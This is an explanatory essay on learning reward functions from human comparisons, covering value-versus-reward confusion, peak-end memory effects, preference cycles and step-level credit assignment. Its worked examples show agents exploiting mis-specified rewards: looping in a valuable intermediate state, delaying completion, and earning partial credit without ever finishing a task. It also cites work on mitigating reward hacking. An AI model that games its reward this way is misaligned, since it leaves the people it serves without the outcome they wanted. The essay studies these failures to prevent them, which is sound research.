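If people judge clips partly by what they expect to happen afterward, a learner that assumes they judge only by the sum of rewards within each clip will attribute the value of those expected outcomes to the states in the clip. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) compares this to an assistant that sees someone choose vegetables over ice cream and concludes that the person likes their taste, when in fact the person eats them only for health.

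They show how bad the result can be with a three-state example, which we can set in a bakery with numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. A robot waits for flour, which arrives on any given day with probability 1/10. It then kneads dough, for a reward of -1. The next day it can bake, which gives a reward of 25 and uses up the flour, or it can go on kneading. A full cycle takes 12 days on average and gives a total reward of 24, or 2 per day.

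A state's value is the total amount by which the rewards from that state onward exceed this average, measured relative to waiting. Baking is worth 25 − 2 = 23, and kneading is worth −1 − 2 + 23 = 20.

| State | True reward | Value |
|---|---|---|
| waiting | 0 | 0 |
| kneading | −1 | 20 |
| baking | 25 | 23 |

Now suppose each comparison shows two single moves from the same state, and people judge by summed reward plus the value of the final state. The shared first state cancels, so the judgments depend only on the values of the states the moves lead to. A learner that fits one reward per state therefore learns the values in the last column. Under those rewards, the normal cycle earns (20 + 23)/12 ≈ 3.6 per day and kneading earns 20, so the best policy is to knead forever. That policy's true average is −1 per day, the lowest possible.

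Even if the learner gets the rewards for waiting and baking exactly right, kneading forever still scores highest when the learner gives kneading any reward above about 2.3. Marklund and colleagues say the result is this sensitive because the agent can't reach the real reward often and can stay as long as it likes in a state that is valuable only as a step towards it. They prove that a learner mistakes value for reward in any finite environment if people judge single moves in this way and the comparisons link all the states. Their proofs that this mistake leads to the worst possible behaviour cover only the three-state example, though they expect similar problems in realistic environments.

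The error is much less harmful if people judge regret, the case that *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines. The learner then mistakes Q*(s, a) − V*(s) for a reward. This is 0 for the best action in each state and negative for every other, so an agent that maximises the sum still picks the best actions. In the bakery, a second day of kneading would score −3. The first case is dangerous because the agent is rewarded for being in a promising situation, where it can stay, when it should be rewarded only for improvements. Even with regret, though, judgments of equally long clips don't determine the level of the rewards, and a learned reward that is slightly too high everywhere can make an agent put off finishing.

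### Remembered pain and planned dinners

We could avoid guesses about the future by asking people to judge experiences that are over. *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues, 1993) describes a study in which participants held one hand in water at 14 °C for 60 seconds. In another trial, they did the same with the other hand, then kept it in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed to 15 °C. Most found the extra 30 seconds less painful but still unpleasant. When they later chose which trial to repeat, a significant majority chose the longer one.

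No sum of moment-by-moment discomfort can produce this choice, because the longer trial contains everything in the shorter one plus 30 seconds of pain. If we fit the logistic model to these answers anyway, the last 30 seconds get a positive total reward, so an agent trained on that reward would be rewarded for providing mildly painful water.

These choices break the rule that adding moments of misery should make an experience worse, a rule that Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993) write "has the force of a logical principle." People's actual evaluations are commonly described by the peak–end rule, under which they average the most intense moment and the last one and neglect duration. If the pain is 8 at 14 °C and 6 at the end of the longer trial, the shorter trial scores 8 and the longer one 7. In a 2022 meta-analysis, Balca Alaybek and colleagues found that the peak–end average correlated at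 about 0.58 with people's later evaluations, roughly as strongly as the average over all moments, while duration had almost no effect. The evidence against summing over moments is therefore stronger than the evidence for peaks and ends in particular, since a plain average ignores duration too.

I would count these results mainly as evidence about memory, rather than as evidence that a sum of rewards fails to describe what people want. The participants in the cold-water study chose from memory, and a person can misremember an experience without having unusual wishes about it. If someone had offered them 30 extra seconds of pain at the end of the short trial, probably few would have accepted. Ratings of long histories collected after the fact may be distorted in the same way.

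Choices about the future don't depend on memory, so they avoid this problem. In 1993 the economists George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec asked people to plan their dinners for three weekends. When the plans had one French dinner and otherwise meals at home, most people preferred the French dinner on the second weekend rather than the first. When both plans also included a lobster dinner on the third weekend, a slight majority preferred the French dinner on the first. The third weekend is the same in both plans being compared, so adding the lobster dinner shouldn't change the preference under any sum of per-weekend rewards. People apparently like to spread their treats out. A defender of sums can still say that a dinner is a different experience when another one is coming soon, but then the state has to include the plans for later weekends.

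### One score at the end

Developers who train language models on comparisons usually treat a whole response as one step, so the rival accounts of judgment coincide. The difficulty returns when a model takes dozens of steps, such as searches and tool calls, and gets a single score at the end. A learner that needs a reward for each step then has to divide that score among the steps.

When the comparisons come from many people, there may be no score that fits them. Suppose three people rank three responses as A, B, C; as B, C, A; and as C, A, B. Each person is consistent, yet two thirds of them prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) uses the same proportions to show that no score can fit. Under the logistic formula, A would have to score ln 2 more than B, B ln 2 more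 than C, and C ln 2 more than A. These three differences would add up to 3·ln 2, but for any three scores they must add up to 0.

A reward model's avoidable loss can be split into two parts. One comes from responses that the model's internal features can't tell apart, and the other from disagreements that no single score can reproduce. Richer features reduce the first part but can increase the second by exposing more preference cycles, in which A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. In tests on synthetic data and three real datasets, the total was often lowest when the features had an intermediate level of detail.

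Their paper is about scores for whole responses, but the split also helps show what a sum of step rewards leaves out. Without discounting, the sum depends only on how often each step occurs, so two histories with the same steps in a different order have the same sum. A final score can therefore be divided exactly among the steps only if a consistent score exists, the order of the steps doesn't matter beyond what the state records, and the steps' contributions are additive.

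Even then, the data may not determine how much each step contributed. If steps a and b always occur together and the pair is worth 10, they could be worth 5 each, or 10 and 0. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) addresses a case of this problem, in which a hand-written reward is corrected using comparisons of whole trajectories. If the written reward ranks two trajectories wrongly, the learner could raise rewards along the preferred trajectory or lower them along the other one. The paper's method favours lowering them, because it assumes that hand-written rewards are usually wrong by being too high. The method gradually weakens this tendency during training in case the assumption is false.

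Another option is to check progress directly. Chen, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *ViStep-RL*, train agents that answer questions about images over many steps. Each task comes with a graph of subgoals, such as reading a word in one picture and later finding which picture it came from. A program verifies a subgoal only if the agent has valid evidence for it and has completed everything it depends on. In the simplest version, progress Φ is the fraction of subgoals verified so far, and the reward for a step is

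Φ(after) − Φ(before), minus a penalty if the step was an error.

This is the increment split again, so apart from penalties the rewards add up to the final progress minus the initial progress. With four subgoals, the agent receives +¼ for verifying one, −¼ for losing the evidence for it, and +¼ for verifying it again, so repeatedly losing and restoring the evidence yields no net reward. If the agent instead received Φ itself at every step, a subgoal verified at step 2 of 10 would add ¼ to the total nine times.

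In a controlled comparison, rewarding changes in progress raised the share of fully completed tasks by 3.2 percentage points over rewarding progress at every step. The complete method reached 60% on 200 test tasks, compared with 48.5% for a standard method that rewards only the final answer. The complete method also changes how the agent learns from individual actions, so the rewards may not account for the whole gap.

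These rewards require someone to supply the graph and a reliable verifier. Chen and colleagues derive both from annotated data, which an open-ended task such as writing a good report doesn't have. The rewards also give credit for partial success, which the final score may not. Suppose one policy always completes three of four subgoals, and another completes all four 70% of the time and none otherwise. Expected progress is 0.75 for the first and 0.70 for the second, so the step rewards favour the first policy even though it never finishes the task.
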